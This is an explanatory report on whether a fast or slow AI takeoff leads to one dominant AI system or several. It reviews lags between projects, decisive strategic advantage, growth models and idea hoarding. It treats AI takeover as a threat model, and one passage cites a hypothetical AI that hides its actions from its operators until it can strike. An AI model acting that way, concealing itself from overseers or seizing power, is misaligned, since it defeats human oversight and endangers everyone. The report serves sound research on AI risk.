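# Does takeoff speed determine how many AI systems dominate?

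## What do "takeoff speed" and "number of dominant systems" mean?

In AI research, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) asked how long takeoff would last and whether a single project could end up in control of the world. People who work on AI risk often argue that a fast takeoff should leave one AI system dominant, because the first system to take off would finish before its rivals had properly started, while a slow takeoff should leave power spread among several systems.

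Authors use both "speed" and "number" in more than one sense, though, and the link can hold in one sense and fail in another.

### Measuring speed

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6* by Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on his book, he calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months and slow if it takes years or decades. In CeSIA's textbook chapter *Takeoff*, a fast takeoff takes days or even hours, and a slow one takes months or years. So a six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom, fast for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and slow for CeSIA. From here on, "fast" means days to months and "slow" means years to decades, except in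 discussions of an author's own categories.

The answer also depends on where takeoff is taken to start and end. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, gives two estimates in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, both conditional on human-level AI arriving by 2100. He gives about a 50% chance that it takes less than three years to go from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. If only tasks in AI research are counted, the chance drops to about 30%. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so the economic measure starts later, when progress has already sped up. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use a different endpoint, when an AI is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence, which could happen well before it is superintelligent.

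Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth. By his definition, which Kokotajlo quotes in a note for the research project AI Impacts, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.) Christiano thinks very good AI will already have transformed the economy by the time extremely good AI appears.

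Kokotajlo also applied the test to historical estimates of gross world product, looking for any doubling that came without an earlier doubling in at most four times as many years. He found two apparent cases, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of farming. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore be very unusual, though the early records are thin.

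A takeoff can be fast by the economic test and still take years, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose, for example, that AI output starts at a thousandth of the rest of the economy and quadruples every year, while the rest stays constant. After about four and a half years, AI output is half as large as the rest, and total output is 1.5 times its starting level. A year later, total output is 3 times its starting level, so it has doubled in a year. In the four years before that doubling began, it rose by only about half. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, even though AI output grew at a steady rate for more than five years.

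With a threefold yearly rise, the example falls almost exactly on the boundary. A comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* also puts the boundary at roughly that rate for a simple model. The commenter, who is Christiano judging by his wording, had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by the doubling test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Over the same period, his probability of a sudden leap in capability had fallen below 10%.

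A takeoff could also happen without showing up in economic output. In a debate over the test (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, said he mainly expected growth to stay at 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. Kokotajlo also thinks GDP is overrated as a measure, because an AI takeover might come before growth accelerates. This looks like a serious weakness when the question is how many systems end up dominant. A rival's chances depend on how much time it has to catch up or prepare a defence, which can be measured directly in calendar time.

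### Smooth but fast

The remaining measure is discontinuity, a sudden jump in capability above the earlier trend, regardless of how long takeoff lasts. As CeSIA notes, people often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably, but a takeoff can easily be one without being the other.

The speed of a takeoff is separate from whether it is discontinuous. If "far beyond human level" means a thousandfold improvement on some scale of ability, an AI whose ability doubles every month gets there in ten months. That takeoff is fast but has no discontinuity, because the AI never improves by more than about 2.3% in a day and anyone with the first few months of data could have predicted the rest of the curve. A slow takeoff can still be discontinuous. If an AI's ability doubles every two years, with one overnight fourfold leap that nobody predicted, the leap saves four years but the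 takeoff still lasts sixteen.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point using Mount Everest, where every spot on the face is at nearly the same height as the spot a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. The post's example is Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and will be significantly superhuman within another year.

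Nor does an AI that improves itself have to produce a jump. Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence as

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance,

where optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. Past a point he calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself. Write *I* for intelligence, *R* for recalcitrance and *cI* for the effort, so that a system twice as smart contributes twice as much. If *R* stays constant, the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c*/*R*)*I*, which is ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69*R*/*c*. A low enough *R* makes that time as short as you like without putting a break in the curve. To get a break, something has to change suddenly, for instance if researchers find one last missing insight and *R*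 collapses. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace, in her summary, doubted that his argument holds, and thought its weakest step was the claim that a project would either grow explosively before crossover or already be close to it.

Whether progress shows a jump depends on what you measure. Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which added only a little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. He also points out that the first nuclear reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical. In his view, some step in the process is always continuous, and this tells you little about whether the effects will be. A claim of discontinuity is therefore incomplete without the quantity that jumps. For the question of who dominates, that quantity would be something like the ability to defeat rivals, for which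 nobody has a trend line.

### What it means to dominate

Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor can have this advantage without using it. In the reading group discussion for *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), one reader suggested the United States just after the Second World War as an example, since it had a few atomic bombs and a head start in making more, and could perhaps have dominated the world but did not try. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it. If people still cannot settle that case with the full historical record, it may be hard to tell at the time whether an AI has such an advantage.

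The advantage also depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. For example, an AI could wipe out humanity and perish in the attempt without ever having been able to rule.

One possible outcome of a takeoff is a *singleton*. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a self-enforcing moral code, if it spreads to everyone and coordinates them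 tightly enough. A singleton may contain many agents with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, but another EA Forum entry adds that the whole must behave roughly like a coherent agent.

So a singleton need not be an AI. A world republic that ran thousands of AI systems and could switch off any of them would be a singleton with no dominant AI system. From here on, a *dominant system* is an AI system that no rival can remove or overrule. An outcome is *unipolar* if one such system remains and *multipolar* if several do.

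Published definitions are looser. In *Multipolar Scenarios*, Raemon and Dakara call a scenario multipolar whenever no single AI or agent takes over the world. This would include a future where humans stay in charge and no AI dominates. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set that case aside by considering only what happens if there is at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with human-level ability in every area).

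### What to count, and when

In this report, the number of dominant systems means the number still dominant when takeoff is over. Suppose six companies have advanced AI systems in the middle of a takeoff, and three of the systems are close enough to the front that any of them could still win outright. If one of those three controls everything two years later, the number of dominant systems is one, not three or six.

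These counts are easy to confuse. CeSIA's chapter defines polarity partly by whether one system pulls dramatically ahead of the others. It also finds elements of multipolarity because several organisations can train large language models, which is a count of who is in the race. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead count survivors. Their basic model starts with two AGIs, and the outcome is unipolar if the first disables the second before the second can defend itself. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* separates the stages most explicitly. It describes an unstable transition in which relative power shifts quickly, followed by a stable outcome that is unipolar, multipolar or an existential catastrophe. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) also considers stability, contrasting one AGI in control of everything with a more or less stable equilibrium among several.

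The number of possible winners causes the most confusion, I think because it describes our uncertainty about who will win but is easily mistaken for a description of how power will be divided. If twenty firms each have a 5% chance of total victory, there are twenty possible winners, but the outcome is certain to be unipolar.

Copies of an AI acting on the same goals count as one system here, however many there are and wherever they run. A million instances of a model working towards a single end are one dominant system, since defeating some of them does not change what the others are trying to bring about. The goals must be for the same result, so two copies of one model that each advance their owner's interests count as two systems if the owners are rival governments. CeSIA treats the similarity of AI systems, which it calls homogeneity, as a feature of takeoff separate from polarity, and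 near-identical systems could still be rivals.

If two AIs with different goals set up a treaty that neither can break, the arrangement could count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition. Under Raemon and Dakara's definition, the world is still multipolar because no single agent has taken over.

### Two claims in one

The familiar argument claims that a fast takeoff leads to one dominant system and that a slow takeoff leads to many. CeSIA states both claims as tendencies. Christiano held something close to both in the 2014 reading group. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI exceptional. A fast takeoff that led to many dominant systems would count against the first claim, and a slow takeoff that led to one would count against the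 second.

| | One dominant system remains | Several remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Fits "fast leads to one" | Counts against "fast leads to one" |
| Slow takeoff | Counts against "slow leads to many" | Fits "slow leads to many" |

If any leader could eventually turn its lead into control, however slowly it pulled ahead, every takeoff would end with one dominant system. "Fast leads to one" would then be true and "slow leads to many" false. If defence were so easy that even a system far behind could make itself impossible to remove, several systems would survive every takeoff, and only "slow leads to many" would be true.

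In both of those worlds, one of the claims holds but speed makes no difference to the outcome. The link depends on how much the chance of a single dominant system differs between a fast takeoff and a slow one. If the chance is 90% either way, "fast leads to one" is a good prediction even though speed has no effect. If it is 60% with a fast takeoff and 40% with a slow one, speed does matter, but neither claim is much use as a forecast.

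## Why would a fast takeoff leave one dominant system and a slow one many?

Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* makes the best-known argument for the link. It compares the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and the next one. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader finishes its takeoff before any other project starts one. If the takeoff is much longer than the lag, the second project is close behind for most of it.

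Suppose the second project is six months behind the leader. If a takeoff lasts one month, the leader is far beyond human level five months before the second project reaches human level. If a takeoff lasts ten years, the two projects' takeoffs overlap for nine and a half years. In general, the overlap is *T* − *L* for a takeoff of length *T* and a lag of *L*, or zero if the lag is longer than the takeoff.

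In both cases, the second project finishes six months after the first, but the leader gets much further in those six months if takeoff is fast. In the one-month takeoff, it completes the whole climb with five months to spare. In the ten-year takeoff, at a steady pace, it covers a twentieth of the climb.

Bostrom thinks it highly unlikely that two projects would be close enough to take off at the same time in a fast takeoff, which in this chapter means one lasting hours, days or weeks. A moderate takeoff could easily involve either one project or several at once. In a slow takeoff, lasting many years or decades, he thinks several projects would very likely take off in parallel, possibly without any of them ever getting far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest.

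### How long are the lags?

To gauge realistic lags, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The lags are his rough estimates, and the last column comes from his list of when other countries followed.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag (months) | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, 1945 | USSR, 1949 | 49 | UK, 1952 |
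| Fusion bomb | US, 1952 | USSR, 1955 | 36 | UK, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | USSR, 1957 | US, 1958 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | USSR, 1961 | US, 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | 4 | UK, 1968 (bought from the US) |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | US, 1970 | USSR, 1975 | 60 | UK, 1979 |

Bostrom concludes that typical lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. That holds if a fast takeoff takes days or weeks, but the evidence is more mixed if it can take several months, because three of the six lags were four months or less. In those three races, a second participant would have joined before a six-month takeoff ended.

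The table also gives some idea of how many systems a slow takeoff might leave. In five of the six races, the third country arrived between five and nine years after the first, and no fourth country on Bostrom's list arrived within ten years of the first. On this pattern, a four-year takeoff would have had at most two participants, and a ten-year takeoff at most three.

These numbers depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion in 1953, and counting from that test would cut the fusion lag from three years to less than one. The races also required a lot of heavy industry, and AI research may require less. Bostrom suggests that mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison, and gives the example of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Academics discovered two of its central ideas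 in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s. The lag was again a few years, though the academics did not know they were behind.

### From a head start to control

Even if the leader finishes first, it ends up as the only dominant system only if four other things are true:

1. The lag does not shrink along with the takeoff.
2. The leader's advances stay private.
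3. The capability gap gives the leader the power to stop its rivals.
4. The leader uses that power.

The lag between projects could shrink before takeoff, because whatever speeds up the leader might also speed up everyone else. If a six-month lag shrinks to two weeks by the time a one-month takeoff begins, the second project starts its own takeoff halfway through the leader's. Bostrom expects some lag to remain however closely projects watch each other, since some will have better staff or better luck with their ideas, and a rival that has backed the wrong approach may need many months to switch. He adds that a very large number of projects would tend to narrow the gap between the first two, but that a technology usually has no more than a handful of serious competitors.

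One reader in Grace's reading group did not see why switching should take months, since a government that had the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach would not win, and that the code might not suit its computers. Both reasons explain a delay, but neither seems to guarantee one longer than a takeoff of several months.

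Followers normally benefit from imitating the leader. Bostrom compares them to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, who lose the shelter if they fall too far behind. An AI project that was far enough ahead might use methods that its rivals could no longer understand or run. It could also keep secrets better than a human organisation, because an AI has no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe. But Bostrom concedes in a note that an AI is software that a thief could carry away on a memory stick.

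The leader may also prefer to sell what it has. Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who could reasonably have expected it to speed up all further self-improvement, but who probably should not have hoarded it to seek power alone. She also points out that an AI could be more capable than the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different parties control its copies.

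Power over rivals comes in degrees. At the extreme, Bostrom imagines a country so advanced that it could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to lay down their weapons. A smaller lead might allow victory only with terrible losses, in which case the leader might well hold back.

The United States held back during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. Bostrom thinks an AI would be less likely to show such restraint. States are usually unwilling to stake everything on a gamble, may follow moral rules, and are unsure what would happen afterwards. Conspirators also have reason to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power, thirty-five of them can then seize it from the other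 twenty-five. An AI acting as a single agent would not have this problem, and the other reasons might not apply to it either, depending on its goals.

### When projects overlap but only one wins

Bostrom adds that even when projects take off at the same time, the leader may finish far enough ahead to have a decisive strategic advantage.

He gives the example of a takeoff that lasts a year, with the second project six months behind the leader, so that their takeoffs overlap for six months. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human level to crossover, where the AI itself starts to do most of the improving, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes at month twelve. The second project does not reach crossover until month fifteen, so it is still improving slowly when the leader finishes.

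This is more of a problem for "slow leads to many" than for "fast leads to one". A ten-year takeoff could also leave one dominant system if most of the progress came in the last three months. Grace notes that before crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed until then. That gives some reason to expect rivals to stay close in the early years, but it doesn't show how close they stay after crossover. The claim that a slow takeoff leaves several dominant systems therefore needs a separate argument.

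### Why a slow takeoff might leave several

Christiano offers an explanation in a guest section of Grace's summary. He starts by observing that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or through one country or coalition in wartime. A small group with better technology does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology is good enough to make up for its size. The group also has a reason to share, because a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it, so the group will usually sell or lease its technology.

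In a war, sharing also risks strengthening the enemy. Even then, Christiano expects countries to form coalitions and share technology within them until at most a handful of competing factions remain. "Slow leads to many" therefore slightly exaggerates his view.

Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity from AI to outcompete the rest of the world. That would make the team equivalent to a ten-trillion-dollar economy. He acknowledged in the comments that this would still be only a modest fraction of world output, which was about sixty trillion dollars by the figure in Bostrom's book. He also said there that a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He considered a 10,000-fold jump conceivable but unlikely.

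A commenter objected that a project does not have to outproduce the world if it can overpower the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to production than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize a dominant AI firm's assets than to let the firm seize theirs. He took more seriously the possibility that AI research itself suddenly becomes much more valuable. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90%. A slow revaluation would not matter much, presumably because others would have time to invest too.

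Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, gave a further reason to expect close rivals. A slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds AGI. He expects the slightly worse system to produce almost as much growth and military capability as the better one. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, quotes his conclusion that in a slow takeoff other actors will already have AGI that is nearly as good as the leader's. The page suggests that this would prevent a takeover because the runners-up could fight back fairly effectively and would soon reach the leader's current level, although the leader would have advanced further by then.

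Coalitions are also useful when rivals are nearly as strong as the leader. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases a common version of the argument, whose supporters often cite Christiano, in which rivals only slightly less powerful than the leader join forces to counterbalance it. If strengths simply add up, three rivals each half as strong as the leader together outweigh it by three to two. If the leader is a hundred times as strong as each rival, a coalition would need more than a hundred members to outweigh it, and there may not be that many advanced AI projects.

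The argument's weak point is its assumption that nearly equal technology gives nearly equal power. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, published as Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky asks which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. His AI example is a system that waits while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators and strikes once it can hide everything, so a small difference in ability leads to a completely different outcome.

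Yudkowsky's examples show that the second-best system might be far less powerful than the leader. But a rival that is six months behind will normally cross the same threshold six months later. To become the only dominant system, the leader has to shut out its rivals within those six months, which is easier to imagine if progress past the threshold is extremely fast.

### A common cause

Takeoff speed and the number of dominant systems might also go together because the nature of intelligence determines both, without either causing the other. This idea comes from a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier worked in AI research.

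*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten post, recounts that Hanson expected AI to develop gradually, with many people inventing and improving many technologies, as in the Industrial Revolution. Grace reports that Hanson thinks the debate is about whether AI has "architectural" innovations, meaning single design choices with very large effects. He said that in nine years of AI research he never saw one architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable ones, and that for most big systems, getting lots of details right mattered far more.

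If Hanson is right, ability comes from a large stock of separate tools. Each new tool improves ability only slightly, so progress is gradual. No single project is likely to invent most of the tools, so projects have good reason to trade tools or copy each other's, and several stay close to the leader.

Yudkowsky thinks there is a general core to intelligence, a view he still relied on in his debate with Christiano. His main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Natural selection had time to add only a modest number of genes to what chimpanzees already had, and it selected our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other. Yet the same brains could later build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that a small change in design can bring a whole range of abilities at once. The first project to find such a change in AI would improve suddenly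 and leave its rivals behind, because they would still lack it.

Christiano answered in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution did not select chimpanzees for general usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find the intermediate steps that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows what is possible, whatever evolution selected for. He seems right that the human case is evidence for a large step in ability. But it is much weaker evidence that only one project would take that step, because many laboratories might be running similar experiments when it came within reach.

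A simple calculation shows how a common cause could produce a strong link. Suppose there is a 50% chance that intelligence depends on a few insights, and a 50% chance that it depends on many tools. If it depends on a few insights, there is a 90% chance of a fast takeoff and, separately, a 90% chance of one dominant system. If it depends on many tools, both chances are 10%. Then the chance of one dominant system given a fast takeoff is

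0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%,

and given a slow takeoff it is 18%. Learning that a takeoff was fast would tell you a lot about how many systems will dominate. But once you know which kind of thing intelligence is, the speed tells you nothing more, because the chance is 90% or 10% regardless.

Some of the connection may also come from the definitions. Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* uses "fast takeoff" for a breakthrough within a small group and "slow takeoff" for an acceleration spread across the broader economy or a large firm. A fast takeoff therefore begins with few participants by definition. But a slow takeoff inside one large firm could still leave that firm's system without a rival.

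The common cause is not fully reliable either. A single powerful insight might fit in a short paper or an email, so progress would be sudden but everyone would soon have the insight. A system made of many parts might depend on one organisation that knows how to put them together. Yudkowsky's own example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. He thinks that most of its pieces had precedents elsewhere in the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them.

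The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if governments deliberately slowed AI down. Suppose governments stretch a six-month takeoff to ten years by limiting the supply of computer chips, and the second project stays a year behind. By Bostrom's lag argument, at least two projects would then be in takeoff at the same time for nine years, whereas in the six-month takeoff the leader would have finished before the second project began. If the outcome depends on a general insight that only the leader has, the extra years make no difference unless a rival discovers or steals it.

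## Does faster progress make the leader's advantage larger?

Bostrom argues that a head start of a few months puts the leading project further ahead of its rival in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. If both projects follow the same growth curve, the difference is easy to calculate.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models AI that improves itself by letting the rate of improvement depend only on current ability *A*:

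d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*).

The time a project takes to get from one capability level to another is then the integral of 1/*f*(*A*) between the two levels, which is the same for every project that obeys the equation. If the second project reaches human level four months late, it reaches every later level four months late. For a short time lead *L*, the capability gap is roughly *L* × *f*(*A*), which grows as long as improvement keeps getting faster.

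If ability grows exponentially and doubles every *d* months, a leader that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the second project. A four-month lead makes it 1.26 times as capable if ability doubles every twelve months, twice as capable if it doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. So a lead that hardly matters in a slow takeoff could give the leader a very large advantage in a fast one.

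If the doubling time is constant, the ratio of the leader's ability to the second project's is constant. It grows only if the doubling time shrinks. For example, if the rate of improvement is proportional to the square of ability, the leader's ability approaches infinity at a finite date. When the leader is *s* months from that date, it is 1 + *L*/*s* times as capable as a second project *L* months behind. With a four-month lead, the ratio is 1.33 a year before the date, 5 a month before it, and about 18 a week before it.

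Ord doubts that AI could follow such a curve all the way, because each round of improvement takes some time, which he calls the generation time. He shows that the curve can become vertical only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. He thinks it would more likely stop shrinking at some limit, such as the time needed to train a new model.

The generation time also affects how much a small lead matters. If each generation takes six months, a project with a four-month lead is one generation ahead for two thirds of the time and level with its rival for the rest. If each generation takes one month, the same project is always four generations ahead. This is why Ord expects self-improvement to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely, even if the second project is only a few months behind.

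*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a more extreme view, the "dominance doctrine". Supporters of this doctrine think that once AI systems set the pace of AI research, any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The equation implies a growing gap if growth keeps accelerating and nothing leaks. But the leader stays the same amount of time ahead, so the growing gap alone does not make the lead insurmountable.

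A constant time lead also requires the two projects to be equally well equipped. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains why a group of forecasters put China only three to six months behind in their scenario, although America had five times as much computing power. They reasoned that progress depends on how much computing power a single project has. America's chips were split among companies, with about 15% of the world's advanced computing power at Google and 5–10% at OpenAI, so China could compete by concentrating most of its smaller share in one national project.

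If one project has much more computing power, its time lead grows during the takeoff. Suppose the second project starts four months late and takes twice as long over every stage. In a one-month takeoff, it finishes five months after the leader. In a one-year takeoff, it finishes sixteen months after. In a ten-year takeoff, it is not quite halfway through when the leader finishes, whereas a rival that started equally late but had the leader's computing power would be almost done. A slow takeoff therefore doesn't let a weaker project catch up unless it can get more resources or learn from the leader.

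### When growth levels off

No growth curve can keep rising forever. Many processes follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. The table shows what happens to a four-month lead if ability follows an S-curve and doubles every month early on. Time zero is when the leader is halfway to the ceiling.

| Months | Leader, share of ceiling | Second project, share of ceiling | Ratio |
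|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 6% | 0.4% | 15 |
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 8.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| 4 | 94% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 94% | 1.06 |

The ratio falls from the start, but the absolute gap is largest at two months, at 60% of the ceiling. Six months later it has almost disappeared. If the leader has done nothing lasting with its advantage by then, it faces a rival of nearly equal ability.

How long this takes depends on how much AI software can improve before it reaches its limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group Forethought, assumes that AI software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after AI takes over AI research, which is between 20 and 53 doublings. At one doubling a month, growth would continue for between 20 months and about four and a half years, and a leader four months ahead would have software about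 16 times as efficient as its rival's for most of that time.

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress will be compressed into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years will be. These estimates come from simulations that hold computing power constant, and they depend heavily on the assumptions used.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate a similar speed-up using historical data on how much research effort has paid off in three areas of AI. If the same returns continued after full automation, and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A four-month lead would then equal forty months of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one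 in this way, but they describe the evidence for an intelligence explosion as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

These calculations give the size of the gap, but not how large it has to be for the leader to dominate. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to estimate this from history. He adopted Christiano's description of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argued that one project could still become able to take over the world.

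He began with a thought experiment in which a great power faces the entire world of thirty years earlier. To compare their strengths, he borrowed the Elo rating system from chess, where a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world around 1910. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years before. He noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

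Kokotajlo argued that if a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

The comparison is rough, partly because a Germany sent back to 1910 would lose its foreign suppliers, and the world might not produce enough fuel for its tanks and aircraft. More importantly, a great power already has a large share of the world's resources, while a company with a hundred-thousandth of them would have to double its share about seventeen times to control them all. Christiano later agreed that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but still doubted that a company could.

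Kokotajlo then had to explain how one project could get so far ahead when the rest of the world would be speeding up too. A common objection was that the project would need to innovate faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project discovers ideas, chooses whether to publish or hoard them, and can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard.

Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has hoarded 100 more, and each of nine rivals has hoarded 50. The rivals have 450 private ideas between them, but each can use only its own 50 and the public ones, for a total of 1,050. The leader can use 1,100. If having more ideas makes research faster, the leader's hoard grows faster than any rival's, even though the leader makes only a small fraction of the world's discoveries.

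For this to work, the leader has to keep its secrets and fund its work. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, because people would still work in human institutions and use much the same internet. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought that a leading project could go about five years without selling its technology, since investors, parent companies or governments might fund it. At the time, DeepMind was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

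Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo argued that an entire economy leaks much more than a single AI project. He also considered whether the other projects could form a coalition and withhold their research from the leader. He thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking to each other. A successful coalition would also amount to another project, which might then dominate.

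In the scenario he found plausible, the leading companies stop publishing early in the takeoff. The first company is a year ahead of the second, but leaks, spying and sales cut its lead to six months by the middle of the takeoff. He compared those six months to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but with his own speed-up of 10 to 100 times, they would equal 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his thirty-year mark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

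Kokotajlo concluded that even in the future Christiano described, there was at least a 30% chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it used that advantage.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed that one of the main steps in his argument was wrong. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. A hoard of ideas can stay the same size, or even grow, while the time a rival needs to match it gets much shorter.

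For example, suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 50 new ideas a year. The leader is then two years ahead. If progress speeds up tenfold and the rival gains 500 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the leader only 0.2 years ahead.

By the historical argument, the lead needed to dominate also falls, from thirty years at 50 ideas a year to three years at 500. Both leads amount to 1,500 ideas. The leader's 100 ideas are a fifteenth of that in either case, so the speed-up has not brought it closer to dominating.

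One reader asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that there was probably a better model based on the lead in ideas. In this example both measures give the same result, because the leader needs 1,500 ideas at either speed.

The mistake seems to contradict the result that projects on the same growth curve keep a constant time lead. Kokotajlo explains the difference using two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but they are still three seconds apart at full speed. Projects' time leads stay constant in the same way if every project hoards all its ideas and has to make its own progress.

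Suppose only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own research and 90% are public. Kokotajlo compares the public ideas to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader still gains a little distance, but both cars speed up, so the gap in seconds shrinks.

To stay two years ahead of a rival that gains 500 ideas a year, the leader has to increase its hoard from 100 private ideas to 1,000. If the leader also gains 500 ideas a year and 10% of them are its own, it adds at most 50 private ideas a year. It would then need eighteen years to add the other 900, even if its rival made no private discoveries.

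Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. He had listed several ways a lead could lengthen: a leading company attracts talent and investment, may lobby for rules that hold back its competitors, and can get more data from having more users. He now thought these effects would have to be very strong to offset the automatic shrinking. He said in a reply that his corrected argument came close to the opposite of the original conclusion, at least for a takeoff in which many projects share the progress.

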